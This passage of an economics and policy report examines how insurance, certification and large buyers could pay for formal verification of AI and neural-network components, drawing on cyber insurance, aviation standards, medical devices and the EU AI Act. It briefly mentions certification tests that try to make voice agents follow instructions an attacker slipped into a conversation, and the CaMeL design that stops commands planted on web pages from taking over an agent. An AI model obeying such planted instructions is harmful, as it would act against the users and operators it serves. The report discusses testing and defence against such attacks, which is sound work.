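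ISO 42001, for example, doesn't mention hallucinations and only requires a company to define and document how it verifies its system. AIUC-1 requires specific safeguards, such as filters that check an answer against its sources, and makes certification depend on tests by an outside assessor. It requires the technical tests every quarter and the full audit every year. Trout and colleagues describe no requirement for a formal proof in any of the four frameworks.

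In February 2026, ElevenLabs (2026) announced the first insurance policy for AI voice agents based on AIUC-1 certification. The company's customers have deployed over three million of its agents, which answer calls, make sales and schedule appointments. The insurers relied on the certificate, for which the agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. The tests included attempts to make an agent invent facts or follow instructions that an attacker had slipped into a conversation. ElevenLabs does not give the policy's price or limit.

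Even if the agents had passed all 5,835 tests, the results would show with 95% confidence only that they fail fewer than one in about 1,900 such tests. If the tests were spread evenly, each category would have about 417, enough to show a failure rate below one in 139. Most callers don't attack the agent, so failures on real calls should be rarer. But if each of the three million agents took one call a day, a failure rate of one in 1,900 would mean almost 1,600 failures a day.

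Test results may be good enough for an insurer. If most failures cost a few hundred dollars, the insurer needs a reasonable estimate of how many there will be, and testing is the natural way to get one. Tests are much weaker evidence about a failure that happens once in ten million calls and costs $20 million.

AIUC both sets the standard and sells the insurance, which could make it strict or lenient depending on who pays the claims. If it shares in the cost of claims, a lax standard will cost it money, which was never true of TRUSTe and its privacy seal. If other insurers pay the claims while AIUC earns fees for each certificate and policy, it has some of TRUSTe's reasons to be lenient. In *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, Goldman (2025) reports that AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, thinks systems that pass the audit "could" get better insurance terms, as cars with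 airbags do.

### Why a proof earns so small a discount

No insurer is known to offer a lower premium or better terms for a formal proof about a learned component. Trout and colleagues recommend a similar discount. Insurers would charge less to cover systems whose safeguards guarantee a result than systems whose safeguards only make an attack harder. Their example is CaMeL, a design that separates an agent's instructions from the data it reads, so that a command planted on a web page can't take control of the agent. They name no insurer that charges this way.

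A proof may reduce premiums by too little to cover its cost. Suppose the warehouse robot maker proves that its network never steers towards an obstacle the sensors have detected. Suppose also that such mistakes account for 5% of expected claims, and the rest come from failed sensors, worn brakes and people who climb over barriers. If every part of the $400,000 premium falls in proportion, the maker saves $20,000 a year. If the part that covers the insurer's running costs stays the same, it saves $16,000. For a proof that costs $300,000 a year, as the drone maker's did, a 5% discount would cover the cost only if the premium were at least $6 million.

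Insurers give much larger discounts in other fields. Trout and colleagues cite reductions of up to about 40% for nuclear plants, based on engineers' safety reports, and up to 25% in cyber insurance for measures such as reliable backups. On the robot maker's premium, these would save $160,000 and $100,000, well short of the cost of the proof. Insurers also base these discounts on broad evidence about a whole plant or company, whereas a proof usually concerns one property of one component.

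Updates also complicate a discount, because an annual policy covers whatever software the robot runs that year, while a proof holds for only one version of the network. The insurer would probably offer the discount only if the robot runs verified versions, and could then refuse a claim after an unverified update. A maker that retrains its network every month might prefer to pay the higher premium rather than verify each version.

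A lower premium can cover the cost of a proof when one kind of failure causes most of the claims. In the earlier infusion pump example, a proof about the monitor cost $200,000 a year and cut expected harm from $600,000 to $300,000. If the maker was liable for all of that harm and its insurer took full account of the improvement in its pricing, the premium would fall by at least $300,000, which is more than the proof cost. Proofs about ordinary code are also getting cheaper. If the robot maker could prove the same property about a monitor for $15,000, even a 5% discount would cover the cost.

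Robot makers could also share the cost of a proof. If 50 of them use the same network from one supplier, and each would save $20,000 on its premium, a single proof is worth $1 million a year to them together. The supplier could recover the $300,000 by charging more for the network. An insurer that covers all 50 could even pay for the proof itself, since it would expect to save $12,000 in claims on each policy, or $600,000 in total. But it would lose the benefit if the robot makers moved to a competitor that offered the lower premium without paying for the proof. In 1894, American insurers dealt with a similar problem by jointly founding Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment.

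The incentive is strongest if insurers refuse cover without a proof. Suppose customers who insist on insured suppliers bring the robot maker $1.5 million a year in profit after premiums. It would then buy the $300,000 proof even with no discount on its premium. A single insurer can't easily impose this condition, because the robot maker will go to another insurer that accepts tests. Imposing it across the market would take a law, a requirement from the reinsurers that cover many insurers, or a loss large enough to frighten all insurers at once.

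## Whether insurers make their customers safer

An insurer that refused cover without a proof would act much like a safety regulator. Some scholars think insurers already do this in other fields. Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing regulation* (2012) that private insurers can replace or supplement much of what governments do about safety, and sometimes do it better.

The argument is that insurers profit from preventing accidents, because once a customer has paid the premium, each accident avoided saves the insurer money. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it, charge less and take customers from its competitors. It may also reward precautions that help people other than the customer. A hidden transmitter that helps police trace a stolen car deters thieves from stealing cars in general, so owners left to themselves buy too few. According to the Cato Institute's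 condensed version of the article, insurers often cut premiums by 20% for owners who fitted one.

The older view in economics is that insurance makes people less careful because someone else bears the loss. Insurers fight this problem, called moral hazard, with deductibles, inspections and higher prices for customers with bad records. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, traces the sceptical case largely to the law professors Abraham and Schwarcz (2022). They think most of this so-called regulation only offsets harm that insurance itself causes. If insured drivers have ten more accidents per thousand than they would without insurance, and their insurer's discounts prevent eight of those, the roads are still more dangerous than if nobody had been insured.

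### When insurance can reduce harm

In an article, Trout tries to work out when each side is right. Trout now works for the insurance start-up AIUC, but did this research before joining and without its funding.

Trout's framework starts with an uninsured company and the reasons it might take too little care. The company may be judgment-proof, meaning it couldn't pay the damages it would owe, or it may expect a government bailout. Its competitors may copy any safety research it pays for, or its founders may be overconfident. Insurance can help only if at least one problem of this kind already exists. Insurance also adds moral hazard, which grows with the amount of cover. It reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses, such as pricing, inspections and research, outweigh that moral hazard.

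Compulsory insurance could make the drone maker with only $10 million to lose more careful or less careful. It turned down the $300,000 verification because that would have saved it only $100,000 a year. If the law made it insure the full $50 million cost of an accident, and the premium followed the risk, verification would save it $500,000 a year and it would buy. If the insurer instead charged every drone maker of that size the same premium, neither verification nor any other precaution would save it anything. Without insurance, the maker would have spent $50,000 on replacing worn batteries early if that cut its own expected losses by $80,000, but with a flat premium it would have no financial reason to do so.

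So this maker will verify its detector only if the insurer passes on at least 60% of the fall in expected claims. If the insurer passes on less than 20%, the maker has less incentive to verify than it had without insurance. The insurer could instead make verification a condition of cover. It wouldn't need to price the policy as precisely, but it might lose the customer.

How hard an insurer works to make its customers safer depends partly on whom it insures. Inspecting one large company costs much less than inspecting a thousand small ones, and people in the industry told Trout that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies with limits above about $100 million. Specialist AI policies have limits of up to about $50 million. Insurers also have less influence over risks that lead to claims only years later. Asbestos injured people in the 1950s and 1960s, but the great wave of lawsuits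 came decades later, when higher premiums could no longer change the behaviour that caused the injuries.

Trout finds that specialist insurers prevent losses better than general ones, and that mutuals, which their customers own, do best. An insurer with few competitors keeps more of the benefit of its safety research, but where liability depends on negligence, it may not want that research to succeed. Courts start from industry custom when they judge negligence, so an insurer that covered most makers of infusion pumps would have reason to discourage any one of them from making formal proof customary, because the others could then look careless.

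Trout expects insurance to improve safety most for rare, very large accidents that hurt outsiders, and less for accidents that hurt a company's own customers, who already press for safer products. The pollution insurance studies Trout cites fit this pattern: insurance for small, frequent pollution did little to reduce it and sometimes made it worse, while insurance for disasters such as leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced them.

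### Boilers, wiring and anaesthesia

Steam boilers are the classic example of insurers preventing accidents, but it is hard to tell how much their inspections helped. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, had its own inspectors examine boilers before and during cover, and could refuse to insure any that looked dangerous. It spent much of its premium income on inspection. Boiler explosions became rare only well into the twentieth century. After an explosion killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, in 1905, the state introduced legal rules for boilers in 1907, and American mechanical engineers published a national code in 1915. Steel and boiler design were also improving. Owners who chose inspection were probably more careful to begin with, so a low explosion rate among insured boilers wouldn't by itself show that inspection prevented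 accidents.

Insurers' joint venture, Underwriters Laboratories, tested wires, switches and lamps before anyone installed them and published lists of those that passed, while insurance inspectors checked the wiring of buildings. Trout, Dattani and Kvist's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* treats this as one of the main precedents for AI but gives no figures for electrical fires. It would be hard to count fairly how many fires the insurers prevented, because electric lights caused new fires while removing those caused by gas and oil lamps, and because many cities wrote the insurers' wiring rules into law. Those laws are good evidence that insurers influenced building practice, but weaker evidence of how many fires they prevented.

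In anaesthesia, insurers mostly contributed information. American anaesthetists were paying very high malpractice premiums in the early 1980s. Their professional society persuaded insurers to open their files on closed claims, and started the Closed Claims Project to study them. Reviewers found that many of the worst injuries happened because a patient stopped getting enough oxygen and nobody noticed in time. The society adopted monitoring standards in 1986, and some insurers charged anaesthetists less if they used pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through a finger clip. Trout and colleagues credit the project with contributing to a sharp fall in deaths.

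The monitors' share of that fall is hard to establish, partly because better drugs and training arrived in the same years. In 1993, Moller and colleagues reported a Danish trial with 20,802 surgical patients. Pulse oximeters caught far more episodes of low oxygen, but deaths and overall complications did not fall significantly. However, the trial could hardly have detected a change in deaths, because if anaesthesia kills one patient in 10,000, only about one such death would be expected in each half of the trial.

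Some of the clearest evidence that an insurer can change behaviour comes from motorists. Trout describes an American study of drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. They were already safer than average when they signed up, and then became 30% safer. An insurer that monitors every journey can reward careful driving almost at once, which a yearly inspection cannot do.

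### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance, which covers data breaches, ransomware and similar attacks, is the nearest precedent for AI insurance. Both involve complicated software that customers keep changing, and many customers depend on the same few suppliers. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, trace the growth of cyber insurance to a 2002 California law that made companies disclose breaches of personal data. Disclosure led to lawsuits, and companies wanted cover for the legal bills, which by 2015 averaged $1.07 million for a breached firm. In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the market. The department hoped insurers would learn from their claims which defences worked and reward them with discounts, as fire insurers do with sprinklers.

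The cyber-insurance market grew, but it didn't produce the hoped-for discounts for good security. Most insurers relied on long questionnaires. A company might truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password, even though it had forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. A technical inspection could catch this. But *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) explains that brokers and customers dislike intrusive checks, and an insurer that insists on them may lose the business to one that doesn't. Insurers therefore set most premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that spent heavily on security paid about as much as a careless one of the same size in the same industry.

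Ben-Shahar and Logue describe how an insurer can save money by checking customers' answers only if they later make a claim. Suppose a false answer saves a company $10,000 a year, and the company has a 2% chance each year of making a $1 million claim. If the insurer caught every false answer and refused to pay, lying would cost the company an expected $20,000 a year. Catching half would remove the gain. But *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) found only one known case of an insurer denying a cyber claim over security practices, and inferred that most insurers never audited. Some have since become stricter. In 2022, Travelers sued to cancel the policy of an electronics manufacturer that had misdescribed its use of multi-factor authentication, and the manufacturer agreed to the cancellation.

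Honest answers also go out of date. Underwriters interviewed for *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (2020) might hear nothing from a customer between yearly renewals, and contracts usually didn't require customers to report changes. At renewal, some checked only whether the business had changed or made a claim.

The response to an attack was worse for safety. Insurers often supplied a lawyer to oversee it, and the lawyer's first concern was the lawsuit that might follow. To keep findings out of court, lawyers limited what investigators wrote down. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) examined the results, drawing on interviews with companies' security teams, breach lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and brokers (Baker, *The Cyberlaw Podcast*, 2022). Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022) quotes the conclusion that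 such lawyers "frequently undermine the long-term cybersecurity of their clients and society more broadly".

The secrecy also made it hard for insurers to learn which defences to require, because their own files didn't always record which ones had been in place when an attack succeeded. Lawyers would have the same reason to keep a verifier's counterexample out of an accident report.

Cyber insurers still made money. Trout reports that they paid out 32.4% of premiums in claims in 2017, the year of the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, compared with the 40–60% that insurers normally aim for. The ratio was that low partly because much of NotPetya's cost fell on property insurers instead. The drug company Merck alone claimed $1.4 billion under its property policies. Ransomware claims then surged in 2019 and 2020, and insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Trout blames the heavy losses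 of 2020 and 2021 on the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected systems, and notes that premiums and loss ratios have since come back down. But a low loss ratio shows only that insurers charged enough, since it would be the same if customers suffered twice as many attacks and paid twice the premium.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same of AI insurance, because outsiders see few AI failures, AI systems are even harder to assess than ordinary computer networks, and there is little agreement on which safeguards work. They make an exception for self-driving cars, whose crashes are public and may be frequent enough to yield good data, and they see some promise in narrow performance guarantees like those Munich Re sells. For other AI systems, they expect insurers to use lawyers and symbolic safeguards to reduce their customers' liability, and to do little to reduce the harm.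 They would rather have governments require incident reports, audits and tests before accidents happen, though they accept that regulators will struggle with many of the same problems.

The Institute for Law & AI, which published one version of their argument, also published a reply, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026). Trout objects that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and have converged on requiring certain controls, including multi-factor authentication. AI systems are also cheap to attack in tests, so an underwriter need not wait for years of claims to assess the risk. Even a crude premium discourages reckless expansion, because it rises as a company uses AI more.

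The reply shows that insurers now have tools besides the questionnaire, but it gives no evidence that scanning or required controls have reduced attacks. A premium based on flying hours would make the drone maker fly less, which may be useful when a whole industry is expanding too fast, but it would give the maker no reason to verify its detector.

Both sides want companies to disclose more about incidents and safeguards, and Trout concedes that insurers sometimes get a better return from spending on lawyers than on safety. Trout proposes liability without fault, which would leave lawyers less to argue about. The precedent is workers' compensation, which makes American employers pay for injuries at work regardless of who was at fault. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, after insurers sent in safety engineers, though machinery was also improving. Ben-Shahar and Logue cite more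 direct evidence that premiums based on an employer's own injury record made workplaces safer, especially at larger firms.

### Insuring a network that keeps changing

Insurers did best with technologies that changed slowly and were cheap to inspect, and where they had enough accidents to learn from.

| | How quickly it changes | Losses to learn from | What a check requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam boiler | Over years | Frequent explosions | A visit from an inspector |
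| Electrical equipment | Over years | Frequent fires | A sample and a laboratory |
| Anaesthesia | Over years | Thousands of claims, pooled nationally | Seeing whether a monitor is in use |
| Company computer network | Within months, as attackers adapt | Many, often unreported | Access to the customer's systems |
| Neural network in a product | At every retraining | Few so far | The network, a specification and a new run of the verifier |

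A boiler changes little between yearly inspections, but if the robot maker retrains its network every month, a yearly inspection covers only one version in twelve. Scans for weak passwords or missing software updates can be automated because they look for the same faults every time. A verifier can also run automatically after each retraining, but it may fail to prove or disprove the property for the new version even though it succeeded with the old one. The insurer must then decide whether to withdraw cover from a product that may be safe.

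The shortage of claims is a harder problem. Suppose verification halves the yearly chance of a serious drone accident, from 2% to 1%. An insurer would need records of about 2,300 policy-years with verification and as many without to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference in its claims at the usual 5% significance level. With 50 drone makers in each group, collecting those records would take 46 years. Car insurers have millions of policies and can answer such questions quickly. An insurer of learned components would have to rely on engineering judgment, as the early boiler inspectors did, or share its records with competitors.

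Ordinary code around the network suits an insurer better than the network itself. Boiler inspectors paid close attention to the safety valve, which had to open at a set pressure however badly the fireman managed the fire. A monitor that stops a robot short of an obstacle does a similar job. Its code, and any proof about that code, can stay the same while the maker retrains the network every month. An insurer could therefore require such a monitor without predicting how the next version of the network will behave. It could also require a log of every time the monitor stepped in. If its lawyers let the engineers read the logs, the insurer would have far more events to learn from than accidents provide.

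## Safety certification in aviation and other regulated industries

An airline may not carry passengers on an aircraft until an aviation authority has approved it, including its software. A company that makes flight computers therefore can't choose a more lenient regulator, whereas a customer whose insurer insists on a proof may switch to one that accepts tests. When a product can't be sold without a certificate, all of its revenue depends on getting one.

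Suppose it costs $5 million to certify a new cockpit computer, and each unit earns $20,000 before that cost. If the maker expects to sell 2,000 units, the certificate is worth $40 million to it, regardless of any effect on accident losses. Certification then costs $2,500 per unit, and most of that ends up in the price because competitors face a similar bill and can't undercut the maker by skipping the work. If the maker expects to sell only 200 units, certification costs $25,000 per unit, which is more than each unit earns, so the computer will reach the market only if customers accept a much higher price.

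The maker pays for assurance to get the certificate, so it will buy the cheapest evidence that the authority accepts. The market for formal proof therefore depends on how much other work a proof can replace.

### How aviation gives credit for proof

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept DO-178C, a 2011 standard, as the way to show that airborne software is fit to fly. Its five levels are based on the worst effect a failure could have.

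| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition, shown to affect the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous, such as a few deaths | 69 | Every decision, in both directions |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No coverage target |
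| E | None | 0 | No coverage target |

For a line of code that sounds an alarm if the aircraft is below 500 feet and its wheels are up, level C requires only one test that triggers the alarm. Level B also requires a test in which the alarm stays silent. Level A requires at least three tests, to show that the height and the wheels can each change the result. Engineers also have to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement.

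DO-333, a supplement published with DO-178C, lets makers use formal verification for some of this work. The method has to be sound, meaning that it never "proves" something false, and the maker has to justify every assumption. Instead of measuring test coverage, the maker shows that its proofs cover every requirement, that the requirements are complete, and that the code does nothing unintended. Some tests on the real hardware are still required, because a proof about code relies on a model of the machine that runs it.

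Published figures on the savings are few but encouraging. Airbus replaced unit tests (tests of small pieces of code) with proofs for parts of the A380's software. In 2003, the French verifier Astrée took 80 minutes on an ordinary PC to prove that the Airbus A340's 132,000-line flight-control program contained no run-time errors, such as division by zero. *Software Model Checking Takes Off* (Miller, Whalen and Cofer, 2010) describes two teams that examined the same part of a drone's flight-control software. The team that used formal verification found 12 errors, while the team that used testing found none and took about 50% longer. Miller, Whalen and Cofer all worked for Rockwell Collins, which had built the tools, and the comparison measured errors found, not the cost of certification.

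A proof should save the most money at level A, where testing costs the most. If a $1.2 million proof replaces $1.5 million of level A tests, the maker saves $300,000. At level C, the same proof might replace only $600,000 of tests, and the maker would lose $600,000.

The manufacturer pays for this evidence at every level. EASA also charges applicants fees for its review. The FAA mostly does not, but it delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees, an arrangement that drew heavy criticism after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. The software involved, MCAS, worked as specified when it pushed the nose down in response to a single sensor that was faulty, so a proof that the code met its requirements would have succeeded.

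### Why a learned component doesn't fit

DO-178C assumes that people wrote the program from requirements. A neural network's weights come from training, so nobody can trace a particular weight to a requirement. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer add in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that test coverage loses its meaning, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100%. In the toy network from the first section, one test with a = 1 and b = 0.5 runs every line of code and uses every weight, but shows almost nothing about how the network behaves on other inputs.

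Specifying the requirements is a more fundamental problem. A company can require a detector to find other aircraft within three kilometres, but it can't break that requirement down into rules about pixels, so the detector's training images serve as the detailed requirements. If those images include no aircraft against a setting sun, the requirements have a gap that no review of the code would find.

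DO-333 does not solve this problem. A manufacturer gets full credit under it only by showing that its formal requirements are complete, and nobody can show that for a detector trained on images.

### EASA's learning assurance

EASA asks for evidence about the learning process as well as the finished product, an approach it calls learning assurance. It developed the idea with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds vision systems for aircraft. EASA describes their first joint study, published in 2020, as a first major step towards defining the approach. Aerospace engineers usually draw development as a V, with requirements on the way down and tests on the way up. The study turned the V into a W by inserting a second cycle, in which engineers collect data, train the network and test it before converting it into flight software.

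The second study ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and, like the first, did not certify a product. According to AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project*, it covered topics the first had left out and developed learning assurance further.

EASA set out detailed objectives in a 2024 concept paper, Issue 2 of its guidance on machine learning. One of them asks the applicant for a bound on G, the gap between a network's error on its training data and its error in service. A classic bound from statistics is

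G < √[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

N is the number of training examples, d measures the complexity of the functions the network could represent, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. If N is one million, d is 10,000 and δ is 1%, the bound is 0.23. The calculation therefore doesn't rule out that a network that misjudges 1% of its training images could misjudge 24% in service. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take about 1.2 billion examples. EASA concedes that such bounds are often too large to be useful for neural networks.

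Testing does much better here. If about 26,500 fresh images are a fair sample of what the aircraft will encounter, they are enough to estimate the error rate to within one percentage point with 99% confidence, however complicated the network is. That may be enough for an advisory system, but it cannot show that failures happen less than once in a billion hours.

EASA's concept paper discusses formal verification under two objectives. For robustness in adverse conditions, EASA calls it "promising" but limited, in the current state of research, to local evaluations, which cover small regions around particular inputs. The guidance comes closest to requiring a proof that the trained network was faithfully converted into the version that flies, rather than a proof that the network is safe. The applicant has to verify that the conversion has not harmed the network's properties, and EASA expects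 that "specific verification methods (e.g. formal methods)" will be necessary.

Public money has paid for some of the research into such methods. In 2023, EASA and the avionics company Collins Aerospace tried formal methods on a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* reports that the methods helped check stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but the tools need further development to handle larger networks. EASA planned to use the results in a two-year project that looked for practical ways to meet the learning-assurance objectives. That project began in May 2022 with money from the EU's Horizon Europe programme.

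EASA is now turning the guidance into rules. It proposed general requirements in November 2025. In June 2026 it released a draft Issue 3 of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and advanced automation (EASA, 2026). AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that the comment period on the proposed rules had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will adapt the rules to each area of aviation. Meanwhile, applicants negotiate special conditions for each project.

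The timetable for the first approvals has slipped as well. Daedalean planned to have its traffic detector certified at level C in 2023. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* gives early 2026 as a possible date for an AI-based traffic detection system, citing EASA's AI programme manager. EASA (2026) described its AI work to Asian and Pacific regulators that September, listing guidance, research and proposed rules, but no certified product. A company that sells only such a product has to pay its engineers for years before the certificate brings in any money.

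### The joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983

Europe and the United States share one standard for ordinary aviation software. The intended equivalent for machine learning has two names, ED-324 at the European body EUROCAE and ARP6983 at the American body SAE. It had not been published by late October 2026, when EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* still listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) had given the second quarter of 2025 as the expected date for a first public version. A first SAE ballot then produced about 1,800 comments, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), and the committee moved its target to June 2026, which it also missed.

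The first edition will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples before deployment and stay fixed in service, on aircraft and in air traffic control, up to level C. It leaves out information security and human factors. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee could not agree on guidance for levels A and B, and EASA will not initially accept learned components at those levels.

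The draft seems to allow formal methods without requiring them. It sets objectives, and applicants propose evidence that meets them. In EUROCAE's video series *AI in Aviation* (2025), two committee members discuss where formal methods fit in. The draft's approach is weaker than that of DO-333, which specifies in advance which tests a proof can replace. The limit to level C also rules out the largest possible savings, because proof replaces the most expensive testing at levels A and B, where learned components are not yet accepted.

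A later edition could give proof a larger role if the FAA's preferences are adopted. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that the FAA dislikes the draft's emphasis on the development process and would rather have evidence about the deployed network itself, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. A formal proof supplies that kind of evidence, unlike a record of careful data collection.

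If the two authorities end up with different rules, makers will have to certify twice. At $5 million per authority, the maker of a product with 400 buyers would need to recover $25,000 per unit instead of $12,500. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and Collins, warn that the extra cost would probably keep machine learning out of aircraft altogether.

### ACAS Xu and other stand-ins for a known function

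The best-known proofs about an aviation neural network concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The system looks up its advice, such as "turn left" or "no conflict", in tables that engineers computed in advance for a huge number of encounters. The tables take up about 2 GB, according to MathWorks' *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks*, while 45 small networks trained to imitate them need about 3 MB.

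In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used a new verifier, Reluplex, to prove properties of neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Genin, Papusha and colleagues report in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight* that Katz's team verified about 50 safety-related properties. One property requires that the network not raise an alert if the other aircraft is far away and much slower. For another property, Katz's team found counterexamples in most of the networks they checked.

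These results made ACAS Xu a standard benchmark, but they fell well short of what a certificate would need. Genin and colleagues point out that a collision depends on the cumulative effect of many decisions, so proving that each piece of advice is sensible doesn't prove that the aircraft stay apart. The networks also may not match the tables that engineers had already checked. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) notes that earlier proofs covered selected properties, and that formal verification had not been used to check whether a network fully agrees with such a table.

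No authority is known to have certified the networks for flight. Software for TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system in today's airliners, is generally level B, so a network performing the same function would fall in the range that EASA excludes. There was also little commercial reason to seek an unprecedented approval, since the networks save only 2 GB of memory.

Still, ACAS Xu had an advantage that most learned components lack, because its networks stood in for a known function and the tables supplied the specification. Other candidates for early approval look similar. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected the first applications to be systems that warn pilots of a possible runway overrun. Urban, in *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, explains formal methods using networks that estimate braking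 distance, which engineers can already calculate by slower methods.

Collins chose such a function for its first application to the FAA. Its Recommended Cruise Level tool advises pilots on the best altitude, using a small network in place of a calculation that takes more computing. The tool is level D because a pilot can ignore bad advice. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that Collins submitted the network's design, operating limits, training data and test results, and that the FAA agreed on what evidence would show compliance. The agreement removes much of the uncertainty for Collins, though it is not yet approval of a product.

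In a session hosted by MathWorks, Collins also described a way to bound the error of a network with few inputs. Engineers divide the range of inputs into small regions and prove for each that the network's error stays below a limit. If a cruise-level network depended on weight and temperature, for example, the proofs would cover every combination of the two, not only the tested ones. EASA's generalisation objective calls for a bound on error, so such a proof could replace a large test set. A camera image with a million pixels would need far too many regions, and there is no trusted calculation to compare the network's output with.

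### Cars, medical devices and the EU's high-risk systems

Outside aviation, too, the maker pays for the assurance, but it often has more say over who checks it.

| Product | Who checks before sale | What a proof earns |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flight software | FAA or EASA, partly through the maker's own staff | Replaces some reviews and tests |
| Learned component in an aircraft | The same authorities, project by project | Whatever the applicant can negotiate |
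| Car, United States | The carmaker | No set credit |
| Car, EU | A national authority and a technical service | No set credit |
| Medical device, United States | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for most devices with learned components | No set credit, but it can support a safety case |
| Medical device, EU | A notified body, except for the lowest-risk devices | No set credit |
| Stand-alone high-risk AI system, EU | Usually the provider | Depends on standards still in preparation |

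American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the regulator mostly acts afterwards, through investigations and recalls. So no authority had to approve Autopilot's use on county roads before Tesla sold it, and a jury considered the issue in *Benavides* instead. In the EU, a carmaker needs type approval before it can sell a model, and pays an accredited test organisation (a "technical service") to examine it.

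Two voluntary documents deal with learned components in vehicles. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, gives guidance on AI in road vehicles and builds on ISO 26262, the industry's main standard for the safety of electronics. UL 4600, first published in 2020, calls for the developer of a self-driving vehicle to produce a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. Both allow formal proof, but neither requires it. ISO 26262 recommends formal verification of ordinary software at its two strictest levels, though less strongly than several other methods. For a carmaker that has already run the required tests, a proof would usually be an added cost.

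Certification is compulsory for many medical devices, but it has not created demand for formal proof. The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, mostly for reading medical images. Companies typically support an application with tests on patient data. At the standard rates for fiscal 2026, they pay a fee of about $26,000 for the most common route or about $580,000 for the most demanding one. The tests measure how often a detector misses a tumour, which doctors need to know, and no one can yet write a formal specification of a tumour.

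The infusion pump is a better candidate. The FDA recommends that makers of infusion pumps submit a safety case, and a proof that the monitor always stops a dangerous flow rate would be strong evidence for it. The FDA can also approve planned changes to a learned component in advance, if the company follows an agreed test procedure. A company could include a verifier in that procedure and rerun it after each retraining instead of filing a new application, although companies that only run tests can get the same benefit.

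In the EU, a private company called a notified body examines most medical devices. The manufacturer chooses and pays this company, much as the plants in Gujarat chose their auditors, though national authorities supervise it. The weakness of this arrangement became clear in 2010, when French inspectors found that the manufacturer PIP had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone and hiding this from its notified body during announced visits. The EU now also requires unannounced inspections.

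The EU AI Act extends compulsory assessment to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. The deadline for most of them was originally August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), postponed it. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, and explains that companies needed the supporting standards first. Firms that sell assurance therefore lose 16 months of compulsory demand for stand-alone systems and a year for built-in ones.

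Under the EU AI Act, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own compliance, so there is much less demand for outside assessors than the "high-risk" label might suggest. A provider that wants to spend little can also interpret vague requirements loosely. The Act requires accuracy and robustness appropriate to the system's purpose, and testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider sets in advance. A formal proof is hard to use under this rule because it doesn't produce a probability.

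The European standards now in preparation could change this by accepting proofs as evidence of robustness. They could build on ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023), an existing standard on formal methods for neural networks that covers solvers and several other kinds of verifier. But such proofs might be of little help to the provider of a job-screening system. A verifier could prove that changing an applicant's recorded sex never changes the score, and the system could still discriminate through the applicant's hobbies or career breaks.

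## Governments and large companies as demanding buyers

Where the law doesn't require a certificate, a large customer can still insist on one. It can fund research into better methods, accept a higher price for an assured product, or refuse to buy anything without assurance.

Suppose an army wants 1,000 drones, the maker earns $1,000 on each, and verifying the obstacle detector costs the maker $300,000.

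| What the army does | What it costs the army | When the maker verifies |
|---|---|---|
| Funds research that halves the cost of verification | The grant | If a proof is worth more than $150,000 to the maker |
| Pays $400 more for each verified drone | $400,000 | At once, because it gains $100,000 |
| Refuses unverified drones | Nothing directly, but it may have fewer bidders | If its profit on the order exceeds $300,000 |

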